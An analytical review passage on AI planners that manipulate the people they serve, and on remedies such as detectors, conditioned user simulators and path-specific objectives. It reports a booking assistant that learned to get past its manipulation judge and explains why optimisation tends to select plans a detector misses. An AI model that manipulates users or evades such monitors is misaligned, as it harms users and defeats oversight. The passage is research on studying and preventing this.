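Another approach is to look at how a person changed instead of comparing them with a reference person. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and may ignore others, and that this requires understanding what caused the changes. Behaviour alone may not reveal the cause. Ward proved that people's behaviour reveals nothing about their preferences if a manipulator can make them do anything and what it makes them do does not depend on those preferences. An observer who merely doesn't know whether people have been manipulated in this way also learns nothing about their preferences from their behaviour. Real manipulators have less control, so behaviour still reveals something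 about preferences. But the behaviour of people who have used a manipulative planner for months is poor evidence of what they would want without it.

### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

Suppose a developer knew every state θ that a person could reach, and exactly how the person would value each step in each of those states. Carroll and colleagues show that this could still leave open which plan to choose. For each state θ, the best plans π are those in

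argmax_π E[Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})],

where the sum runs over all steps and every step is valued by the same θ. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no plan belongs to all of these sets. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best plan for the original Bob never shows him conspiracy theories, and the best plan for the converted Bob always does.

The ambiguity matters more because the numbers alone may not be enough to decide which Bob to trust. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. The tired Diana gives 10 points to a step without a nudge and −100 to a step with one. The energetic Diana gives 100 points to a nudge and −100 to its absence, even for times when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in Bob's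 case, and the actions change Diana's state in the same way.

Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the recommender to leave Bob alone. A rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. The music teacher and the fitness coach could pose the same problem, since the pupil and the runner both end up happy with something they would once have rejected.

One objection is that the numbers leave out relevant facts, for instance that the theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant for a system that deals with many kinds of people and topics. They also suggest letting people say directly which changes in themselves they would welcome, which their formalism cannot express. The argument needs only some pair of cases with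 the same numbers and different right answers. Such pairs probably exist with more realistic numbers than the tired Diana's −100, which may seem exaggerated for a reminder to exercise. It is also uncertain whether the trainer should nudge Diana, because she has asked it not to.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight ways of scoring plans for people who change. The table shows the best plan under each objective in three of their examples. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, Diana starts out tired, and the third person is the man who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life.

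| Objective | How it judges a plan | Bob | Would-be poet | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | Shows theories | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final reward | Every step by their preferences at the end | Shows theories | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Nudges her |
| Initial reward | Every step by their preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
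| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences they would have had if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but preferences must develop as if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by current preferences | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
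| Privileged reward | Every step by one state that the developer considers correct | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |
| ParetoUD | No reachable state may prefer that the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

Final reward gives the most freedom to manipulate. It ignores Bob's original objection, so converting him is rewarded even in a one-step plan. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

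Initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward all protect Bob, but they fail the poet because optimizing them means acting on his ambition. Privileged reward is only as good as the developer's choice of which state to trust. Even if the developer chooses well, the person may not stay in that state. For example, if the developer trusts the poet's ambition, the poet does not stay ambitious.

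ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, tries to avoid taking sides. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total that a person in state θ would give to plan π. A plan is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ.

Among the plans that pass, ParetoUD picks one that cannot be improved for any state without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because showing him a single conspiracy theory lowers the original Bob's total by 110 points compared with doing nothing.

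Leaving people alone is not always kind, as the example of the energetic Diana shows. ParetoUD can also allow dubious influence. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The best plan under ParetoUD makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. Every reachable version of Charlie prefers this to drinking one, but Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether the plan is acceptable.

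The paper concludes that each of the eight objectives either risks causing undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The evidence is a handful of invented examples, and the paper acknowledges that calling a plan good or bad is the authors' own judgement. One bad result shows that an objective isn't safe in every case, but not how often real systems would fail. Someone may find a better ninth objective, though one that used only the numbers would still have to treat Bob and Diana alike.

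### Settling for acceptable trade-offs

Carroll and colleagues suspect that there is no correct answer to how a system should serve a person whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends, pupils and patients in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do so. They compare the problem to combining the preferences of different people, where theorists have proved that no method satisfies every reasonable demand, and societies use imperfect methods anyway. The trade-off is between a system that acts only where all of a person's possible selves would agree, and so often does nothing, and one whose developers decide which influence is acceptable, and are sometimes wrong.

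The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less than identifying the feature that makes an influence look manipulative and asking whether that feature is a problem. A fitness company could forbid false statements about a user's progress and require the coach to ask about the ten kilometres before dropping them. These rules would have prevented the reassurance without requiring the company to define manipulation. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that platforms could also ask users what influence they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on the site next month, but noted that a company may have financial reasons to ignore the answer.

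The comparison with human helpers is weaker when the helper is a planner. A planner searches thousands of possible remarks for the one that gets the best reaction, which a friend with only a rough sense of what is acceptable doesn't do. The planner is therefore much more likely to find the harmful messages that a rough rule allows. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant found such messages after a judge stopped it from lying.

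## Screening out predicted responses that look manipulated

A rough definition of manipulation may still be good enough for a filter. The user simulator generates the predicted responses, the program throws out those in which the person seems manipulated, and the planner chooses based on the rest.

This proposal has two forms. In one, a detector, usually another language model, reads each plan with its predicted responses and rejects the whole plan if it finds manipulation. The planner then picks the highest-scoring plan that passed. In the other, the developer conditions the simulator on a statement c, such as "this person has not been manipulated", so that it predicts how an unmanipulated person would respond. The planner then maximises E[R(h) | a, c] instead of E[R(h) | a].

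Discarding single responses is riskier than rejecting whole plans. Suppose the simulator generates ten responses to a message. Nine show someone giving in to pressure, and in the tenth the person notices nothing wrong and rates the message 9 out of 10. If the planner discards the nine responses that show pressure, the message averages 9 and scores higher than an honest message that averages 6. To prevent this, the planner has to count the discarded responses against the message.

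### The best plan that passes

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, of which 100 are manipulative and score higher than all the others. The detector passes every honest plan and has an independent 5% chance of missing each manipulative one. On average, 905 plans pass, of which 5 (about 0.6%) are manipulative, so a developer who audited a random sample of them would think the detector was excellent. But the planner takes the highest-scoring plan that passes, which is honest only if the detector caught all 100 manipulative plans. The probability of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the planner picks a manipulative plan about 99.4% of the time.

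Bringing this down to 5% would require a detector that misses only about one manipulative plan in 2,000. Even with that detector, if the search covered 100,000 plans with the same share of manipulative ones, the best survivor would again be manipulative more than 99% of the time.

A real detector's errors are probably correlated, because similar plans fool it in similar ways. If all 100 manipulative plans use the same trick, and the detector has a 95% chance of recognising it, the planner picks a manipulative plan 5% of the time. If the plans are split evenly among ten tricks, it picks one 40% of the time. Correlated errors therefore make manipulation less likely on average, but they also make failures systematic, because a detector that doesn't recognise a trick will let it through in every conversation.

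The example also assumes that manipulative plans always score highest, which is too pessimistic for many uses. In the table, honest plans' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Except in the last row, manipulative plans' scores follow the same distribution, shifted up by the advantage in the first column. The detector again has an independent 5% chance of missing each manipulative plan.

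| Advantage of manipulative plans | Planner picks one, without a detector | Planner picks one, with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.6% |
| 1 standard deviation | 71% | 8% |
| 2 standard deviations | 99% | 44% |
| 3 standard deviations | over 99.9% | 85% |
| Always higher | 100% | 99.4% |

The same detector is very useful where manipulation pays a little and nearly useless where it pays a lot.

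Random false alarms do little harm. If the detector also rejected half of the 900 honest plans at random, the average score of the best remaining one would fall only from about 3.2 to 3.0. A developer can therefore set the detector to reject anything doubtful. The loss is larger if the false alarms fall on the best honest plans, such as a frank warning that rightly frightens someone.

### How reliable detectors are

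The 5% miss rate is invented, and nobody seems to have measured a real one for messages that a planner selected. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which describes a chat interface that warns people when an assistant is manipulating them, reports a discouraging result. To see whether a program could identify the manipulation from the text alone, two of the researchers separately labelled 100 replies from an assistant instructed to steer people towards a harmful aim. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model's agreement with them was hardly better than chance, between 0.01 and 0.11.

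The labels identified the tactic and hidden aim in each reply, chosen from 17 tactics and five aims. Two people can agree that a reply is manipulative but disagree about whether it uses flattery or an appeal to authority, so the result doesn't show how often a detector would miss manipulation if it only had to classify replies as manipulative or not. The result also concerns the assistant's replies, not the responses of the people it was talking to.

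Smith and colleagues abandoned the classifier and had the assistant record its tactic and aim before writing each reply. The interface based its warnings on these records. The 238 people who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points towards the harmful aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for the 250 people who did not. Accurate labels are worth having, and a developer who controls the planner can sometimes get them from the planner itself. GDP-Zero, for example, stores moves such as "emotional appeal" in its search tree. But a planner that only ranks finished messages has no tactic label to provide, because it never chooses a tactic.

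Detectors do much better with narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a language model judged whether 90 replies broke a specific written rule. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (0.76). A developer could write such rules for a planner, though they would cover only the kinds of manipulation that someone had thought of. And if two people disagree about one reply in nine, a developer cannot use their labels to confirm that a detector misses only one in 2,000.

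Overall scores for manipulation are less consistent. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) had GPT-4o and 14 trained annotators score 1,680 conversations for 15 strategies, including false urgency and emotional blackmail. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120. The correlation between GPT-4o's totals and the human ones was 0.46 after adjusting for each annotator's scoring habits. GPT-4o had also read the assistant's private reasoning, which a detector may not have. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and newer ones may be better judges.

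Even a perfect detector of manipulative techniques could let a lot of influence through. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy. They told one version to use manipulative techniques and another not to deceive. A language-model judge found at least one of eight techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed people's views more often than printed arguments did, with no significant difference between the two versions. A filter for these techniques would have let through more than 90% of the second version's replies. Some of those replies may have influenced people through honest argument, which a filter should allow.

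Shen and colleagues found a similar gap when they applied earlier detection methods to the PUPPET conversations. Of nine scores, only an overall rating of persuasiveness was related to how far people's beliefs moved, with a correlation of 0.14. The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. A planner gains from the change in the person, and these scores barely predict its size, though the methods may be good at finding manipulative language, as their designers intended.

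### Signs of manipulation in the response

People who are being manipulated rarely show it in their responses, so a detector that looked only at the response would struggle to catch manipulation. Smith and colleagues' interface flagged manipulative replies on the screen from early in the conversation, yet only 4.6% of the 1,927 messages these participants wrote challenged the assistant's motives, and 40.5% showed no resistance. Participants who went along more often moved further towards the harmful aim, but the correlation was only 0.28. Honest help also gets cooperative replies, so a detector that rejected every plan predicted to get one would reject most good plans.

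Yue and colleagues report a much stronger relationship with simulated people. When they averaged the results by model and type of situation, the correlation between manipulation and the users' resistance was −0.89. However, the same judge scored both, and the simulated users, unlike real people, had instructions to waver 30–60% of the time when the assistant touched on a weakness. A detector that relies on simulated responses is also affected by the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts a calm, thoughtful answer to a manipulative plan, the plan won't look manipulative.

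Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to get past its judge, but none of these studies tested a detector on messages selected because they got past it. Until someone runs that test, a developer has reason to use narrow rules, reject doubtful plans, keep the search short and audit the plans the planner picks.

### Conditioning the simulator

The second form of the proposal would have the simulator predict only unmanipulated people, so that no plans would need to be rejected. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains how conditioning a model's predictions in this way works. It treats a language model as a predictor of the texts that the world would produce. A prompt amounts to the information that a certain text exists. The model infers what situation probably led to that text and predicts what would come next.

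Hubinger and colleagues wanted to use such predictions to obtain research from simulated human scientists. They set aside direct planning because a planner looking for actions that make people happy could choose one that only makes them look happy on camera. They thought preventing this would probably require access to what the model knows about the world beyond what the camera would show. Their analysis of conditioning still applies to a planner that tries to do without such access.

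The main difficulty is that a developer can condition on observations but not on facts. A developer can ask for a future in which a camera shows a diamond in a vault. This doesn't guarantee that the diamond is there, because a thief could have taken it and put a screen in front of the camera. For a user simulator, the observations are texts. The developer could condition on the runner writing that nobody pressured her, or on her saying a year later that she was glad of the advice. How much such a text helps depends on how much more often unmanipulated people would produce it:

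odds of manipulation afterwards = odds before × P(text | manipulated) / P(text | not manipulated).

Suppose a message manipulates half of its readers, and 90% of the unmanipulated readers and 80% of the manipulated ones would say that the decision was their own. Keeping only the responses that say this lowers the share of manipulated readers from 50% to just 47%. The better hidden the influence, the closer the two rates are, and if nobody can tell that they have been influenced, the screening has no effect.

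The developer could also condition on a detector classifying the response as unmanipulated. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this approach for a different problem, where a supplied image might contain inconsistencies that the model treats as evidence that the image is fake. The developer conditions on another model classifying a picture as containing a dog, instead of supplying the picture itself. In a planner, this is equivalent to discarding the responses that the detector rejects, so manipulated responses that the detector misses remain.

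Conditioning also changes what the model infers about everything else. In one of the paper's examples, learning that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that it was already there yesterday. Suppose the developer asks how the runner would respond to the false reassurance, given that it did not mislead her. The most likely explanation may be that the reassurance was true. The model then predicts the delighted response of a woman who really is doing well, and the false message keeps its high score. If the prompt says that she has fallen behind, the model must infer another explanation, perhaps that she didn't believe the message or never read it. In both cases, the prediction is about someone other than the coach's actual user.

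### Improbable conditions

A developer might respond by demanding more evidence that the person is uninfluenced, such as independent reviews and statements from friends. Each addition makes the situation less likely to arise naturally, so other explanations become relatively more likely. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model may infer that it is continuing fiction, or a prompt that someone wrote to extract a prediction. It may even infer that a powerful AI system has faked the evidence. They saw a harmless case of such inference when a version of GPT-3.5 ended an essay on the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it. The model's further training after it learned to predict text may also explain the remark.

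They argue that the risk of a hidden manipulator sets a limit on how unlikely a safe condition can be. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a manipulator who can produce any evidence the developer asks for, and q the probability that the evidence would arise honestly if there were no manipulator. After conditioning, the probability of the manipulator is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If p is one in 1,000, this comes to 1% when q is 10%, 50% when q is one in 1,000, and 99% when q is one in 100,000. So a condition that seems strict enough to rule out manipulation can make manipulation the best explanation for the evidence.

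The argument is theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues had a superintelligent manipulator in mind. An ordinary sales chatbot cannot forge an independent review, so for everyday uses more evidence may well help. Lack of data is probably a more immediate problem. Few texts record someone receiving a highly optimised message and demonstrably keeping their own judgement, so the model has to extrapolate. It may also revert to what was most common in its training data. For example, a model told to describe a history without an industrial revolution might still mention aeroplanes.

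### Precautions

Hubinger and colleagues propose several precautions and describe the limits of each. Their simplest advice is to use conditions that are no more unlikely than necessary. A developer can try a series of increasingly unlikely conditions, measure how much each improves the results, and stop when the results no longer improve. For a user simulator, this favours ordinary conditions, such as the runner having discussed the message with her sister, rather than a guarantee of perfect independence.

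The developer can also choose conditions that make powerful manipulators rarer for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of computer chips or a date in the near future. If the developer also wants to condition on a large change in society, it should first add a mild condition that delays advanced AI. Otherwise, a hidden AI system may be the best explanation for the change.

A developer could also train the model only on text from before capable AI systems existed, which lowers p, or fit a user simulator only to people who have never talked with an optimised assistant. This leaves less data, and the simulator would be worse at predicting how people respond to the messages the planner wants to compare. Labelling the training text with dates and sources would make it easier to ask for text from a particular period, although a label is also only an observation and could be false. Removing AI-written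 text from the training data is less effective than it sounds, because text written by people whom an AI system has influenced would remain.

Predictions can also affect the people they describe. A forecast that a stock will fall may cause people to sell it, which makes the forecast come true. Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning the model on a world where people agreed to ignore the prediction if a random number generator gave a certain result, and where it gave that result. They are generally pessimistic about this, partly because the model might assign a substantial probability to someone having tampered with the generator.

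Finally, they recommend making many short predictions separately, because feeding each prediction into the next would make the situation steadily less likely. But the more responses are sampled, the greater the risk that one of them is manipulated. If each of 10,000 predicted responses has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of coming from a manipulated person, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Taking a majority vote among similar predictions could help, as long as a single bad one does no harm by itself. If a planner instead ranks messages by their best responses, one manipulated response with a very high score can decide which message it sends.

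## Scoring plans as if the person had not been influenced

When a developer conditions the simulator on the runner being uninfluenced, the model has to infer why she was uninfluenced, and that changes its other assumptions about her. A developer can avoid this by setting the simulated runner's state directly. The program first predicts what the runner would want and believe without the message. It then gives the simulated runner those wants and beliefs, whatever the message says, and predicts her response. Changing the runner's goals doesn't raise a message's score, because the simulated runner keeps the goals predicted without the message.

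*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this idea into a general method. The method builds on a kind of diagram that shows which variables a system would benefit from influencing.

### A diagram test for control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a decision problem with a causal influence diagram. Its nodes are the system's decisions, the utilities that add up to its score, and everything else that matters. An arrow means that one node causally affects another, and arrows into a decision show what the system knows when it decides. For the fitness coach, the main arrows are:

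- message → human state θ → rating
- message → rating

The second line covers everything the message does for the rating without changing θ, such as providing a workable schedule.

Let U be the total score and X some variable. U_{X_d} is the score if X took the value it would have had under another action *d*, while everything else followed from the action the system actually chose. The system has a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, there is some *d* for which the expected values of U_{X_d} and U differ.

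A diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. If there is no such path, either the action cannot affect X or X cannot affect the score, so giving X the value it would have under a different action does not change the score. To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues take any diagram with such a path and construct a case where each variable on the path copies the one before it, so that the score depends on X.

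A developer can apply the test before knowing any numbers, but it doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It also leaves out variables that the system would benefit from controlling but can't. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once but usually has no move that would bring that about.

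The coach has a control incentive over θ because a path runs from the message through θ to the rating. No program that talks with people can remove the arrow from the message to θ. But the developer can compute the score from a θ that the message did not affect.

### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if nobody can easily write down a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily turn out badly. A person's political beliefs are an example. Ranking such beliefs may be wrong in itself, and even if a correct ranking exists, few people would trust a company to write it. The law can also make something subtle. A trading program's owner knows which share price would be best for business, but rewarding the program for moving the price could amount to market manipulation.

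The rest of the world is robust state, which the system may use to achieve its goals. Parts of a person's mental state can also be robust. In their recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' tastes as delicate but their loyalty to the site as robust, because they see nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

### Holding the person's state at its default

For a single message, the method has four steps:

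1. Choose a default action ā, such as sending nothing this week.
2. Predict the delicate part of the person's state under the default, p(θ | ā).
3. For each message *a*, predict how a person in that default state would respond to it.
4. Send the message with the best average score.

The ordinary simulated score and the path-specific score differ in one place:

ordinary: Σ p(θ | a) · E[R(h) | a, θ]

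path-specific: Σ p(θ | ā) · E[R(h) | a, θ].

These forms assume that no hidden factor affects both θ and the response. The message still affects the response directly, but no longer through θ.

Suppose the woman would have kept her goal of ten kilometres if the coach had sent nothing.

| Message | Ordinary simulated score | Path-specific score, same simulator | Path-specific score, perfect simulator |
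|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reassurance that lowers her goals | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Odd phrase | 9 | 9 | 2 |

The reassurance's score falls from 8 to 3 because the simulated woman still wants to run ten kilometres. The odd phrase keeps its score of 9, which never depended on changing her, so the planner still sends it. If someone also corrects the simulator, the planner sends the honest plan.

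The score of 3 also depends on what the developer holds fixed. If the program fixed only her goals and let her beliefs change, the simulated woman would still want to run ten kilometres but would now think she was doing wonderfully. She might then rate the reassurance even higher. Fixing everything in θ would be too strict, because the honest plan helps by telling her something new, that three runs a week would be enough. The scores in the table assume that the developer fixes her goals and the view of her progress that she would have got from her running log anyway, but lets her learn about the schedule.

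### Why the incentive disappears

Farquhar and colleagues prove their result for plans with many steps. At each step, the world has a robust state, such as how often the woman runs, and a delicate state, written θ here. In the real diagram, arrows lead from the system's actions and the robust state to later values of θ. The proof removes those arrows, so θ develops as it would have after the default action. No path then leads from the action through θ to the score, so the diagram test rules out a control incentive.

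The proof must also show that a planner using the path-specific score has the incentives of this reduced diagram. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, in which the effect of an action along chosen paths is its total effect in a modified model where every variable that depends on θ receives the default θ instead. The path-specific score therefore differs from the total score in the modified model only by a constant that is the same for every action, so the same actions maximise both.

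To use the result, a developer needs an estimate of the default θ at each later step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, applying a rule for how people usually change, or keeping θ at its present value. If the estimate depends on the action being scored, even indirectly, the incentive to manipulate returns.

In a small example from the paper, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The short path earns 10 points and the long path earns 1. An ordinary planner pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific planner scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so pushing adds nothing to a plan's score and the planner takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent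 act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the clear path.

A coach built this way would likewise adapt if the woman changed her own goals. But it would also adapt to changes it had caused by accident, so its side effects could build up from week to week.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the program sampled ten users and a neural network picked an article for each. A click earned 1 point and made that type of user more likely to return. Whether or not they clicked, users became slightly more interested in whatever they were shown. Training ran in 20 environments for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst. This selection favoured recommenders whose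 users had become easier to predict.

The path-specific versions changed the score used to decide which recommenders to copy. One version calculated it as if users still had their original tastes. Another used the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step.

Across 100 repetitions, all three versions slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, with the one based on random recommendations doing slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier remedy, which keeps moving recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end. The moves also made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more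 often.

Removing the incentive to manipulate slowed the drift in simulated users' tastes, but none of the versions stopped it. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because simulated users always grow fonder of what they see.

### Influence as a side effect

The method is safe only if θ is also stable, meaning that actions not intended to change it are unlikely to change it harmfully. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable, manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right way but not through any amount of fumbling.

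*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives a diagram test for side effects like the one that changed the would-be poet. A system has an impact incentive over a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable away from some baseline, for whatever reason. A diagram allows an impact incentive whenever the action affects both the variable and the score, even along separate paths. Almost any useful assistant meets that condition, so an impact incentive remains possible even though path-specific scoring removes the control incentive over θ.

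A reply to Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, gives an example of what the method achieves and how it can fail. A program chooses a series of five posts, and a user who doesn't click on one leaves the site. Each cat post has a 50% chance of a click. The first panda post has a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks on it becomes so keen on pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get 0.97, so an ordinary planner shows pandas. If the planner instead holds the user's interests fixed, every panda post has a 40% chance of a click, five of them get 0.66 clicks on average, and the planner shows cats.

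Suppose the first panda post had a 60% chance of a click. Five panda posts would be worth 1.38 clicks even with the user's interests held fixed, so the path-specific planner would show them, and the user would become obsessed with pandas anyway. Real content may often be like this. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who would be radicalised by the posts that most interest them given their present views.

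Whether people's minds are stable in this sense is an empirical question. One example can show that a system is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that it is stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because they already withstand influence from many directions. This argument is weaker for someone who gets most of their advice from one assistant.

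### The default action and welcome influence

The default has to be harmless too. If the developer's default is the company's existing coach, which flatters everyone, then in the default state the woman has already given up on ten kilometres. The reassurance scores 8 again, and the proof still holds, because the planner gains nothing by changing her further. Choosing a default raises the same disputes as choosing any other picture of an uninfluenced person.

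Even with a harmless default, this method gives no credit for welcome changes, and neither does any other comparison to the person the system would have left alone. A music teacher who planned this way would never choose string quartets because a pupil might come to enjoy them, and a program that treated a woman's fear of flying as fixed would get no credit for easing it by telling her how rare crashes are. The method allows both kinds of help but gives the planner no reason to offer them, and a less helpful message that pleases the person as they are will usually score higher.

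A developer could leave musical taste out of the held state so that the teacher gets credit for changing it. The teacher would then also get credit for making the pupil love whatever was easiest to teach. Farquhar and colleagues call choosing what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision. Developers have to make that decision before they can apply the method, and the method doesn't help them make it.

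### Learning goals without influencing them

A related proposal concerns systems that learn their goals by asking people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls the learning riggable if the system's actions can shift, on average, which goal it learns. It calls the learning uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the system discovers but cannot change.

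The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1, and the child adopts whichever career the parent names. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose a developer tells a system to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. The system can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what would have been in the envelope had the developer never switched the system on, the system gains nothing by forging a note, because the forgery is not evidence of what would have been there. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their method, in which the delicate state is the goal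 being learned.

Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner on a small grid, where each move subtracts 0.1 points. The counterfactual learner's goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, and the table shows both learners' scores by that standard.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its true score | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then takes the banker's reward | 9.5 | 9.9 |
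| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's reward | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, each answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say but makes the trip anyway, because her answer counts only after she gives it. In the second, the learner avoids asking because an answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. It counts itself as half a banker and expects 4.9 points, though its true score is below zero.

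A weaker condition requires that the system cannot shift its goal on average, but this does not prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the program can reverse its goal, so that it gets a point when its opponent wins. The chance that its goal is a white victory is one half either way, but the program will reverse the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

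Uninfluenceable learning has its own drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable, so a developer has to decide many things in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Uninfluenceable learning also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the AI in the heroin example could not influence the preferences it was learning about and still forced the drug on people.

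### Questions that experiments cannot settle

A path-specific score describes a person who has experienced a plan's results but whose mind is as it would have been without them. Experiments can in principle determine this score for a single step. They generally can't for longer plans, as Farquhar and colleagues note, citing an earlier theorem about causal diagrams. The problem arises when the action causes an event that affects the score both through θ and along a permitted path.

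Suppose the coach's plan gets the woman running three times a week. The running makes her fitter, which should count in the scoring. It also makes her like running more, but the developer has decided to hold that preference fixed. The planner therefore has to estimate how she would rate the next month's plan if she had done all that running but liked it no more than she would have without the coach. No experiment can produce this woman, so the estimate has to come from the assumptions in the developer's model. Carey points to Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study of recommenders for an example of suitable assumptions, since they inferred users' hidden preferences from gradual changes in what the users chose.

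Armstrong and Gorman show how a model can fit all the data and still get the counterfactual wrong. In their example, a mobile game matches new players with stronger opponents to sell weapons. New players know that a sword and a more expensive mace are equally good. Losing to an opponent with a mace makes a player overrate maces, and also teaches them a little about using one. The developer holds the player's opinion of the weapons fixed and lets their skill change.

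In the data, the inflated opinion and the new skill always appear together, so the data can't show which one leads a player to buy a mace. One model attributes the purchase to the inflated opinion and predicts no sale if that opinion is held fixed, as the developer intended. Another attributes it to the new skill and predicts the sale anyway, so the planner keeps matching players with mace-wielding opponents. Even if the data included a few players who gained the skill without the inflated opinion, they may be unusual. One might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks, and the planner would then treat every player like the artist.

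In reply, the researchers who proposed the method agreed that a system without a control incentive may still influence people as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was worse, because a system could learn to act just as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

### Asking a language model for the counterfactual

A generative simulator can at least produce an answer. A developer could have it simulate a week in which the coach sends nothing and write down the woman's goals and beliefs at the end. The developer could then give those goals and beliefs to the simulated woman and have her rate the coach's message. The simulator that Moore and colleagues built for studying persuasion stores a person's beliefs as an explicit network. This would make the method easier, because a program could freeze part of the network while the simulated person reads and replies.

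Researchers already use simulated people to answer similar questions. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant writes a draft, predicts how the user will reply, and may revise the draft before sending it. The user sees only the final draft, so after the conversation the researchers ask the simulated user how it would have replied to each discarded one. They use these answers to train the assistant to make better predictions. The method does not hold the user's state fixed, so a draft that won the user over by manipulation would get a favourable reply.

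*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language-model agent draw a causal influence diagram of its own task, consult it when making decisions, and revise it as it learns more. This may help the agent notice risks, but it does not change how the agent is scored, so any control incentive remains. The training method MONA does change the score, but Farquhar and colleagues designed it to remove incentives that run through later steps. The coach's reassurance works within one step, so MONA would leave the incentive to reassure in place, while path-specific scoring would remove it. Nobody seems to have tested path-specific scoring on a planner that uses a language model to simulate people.

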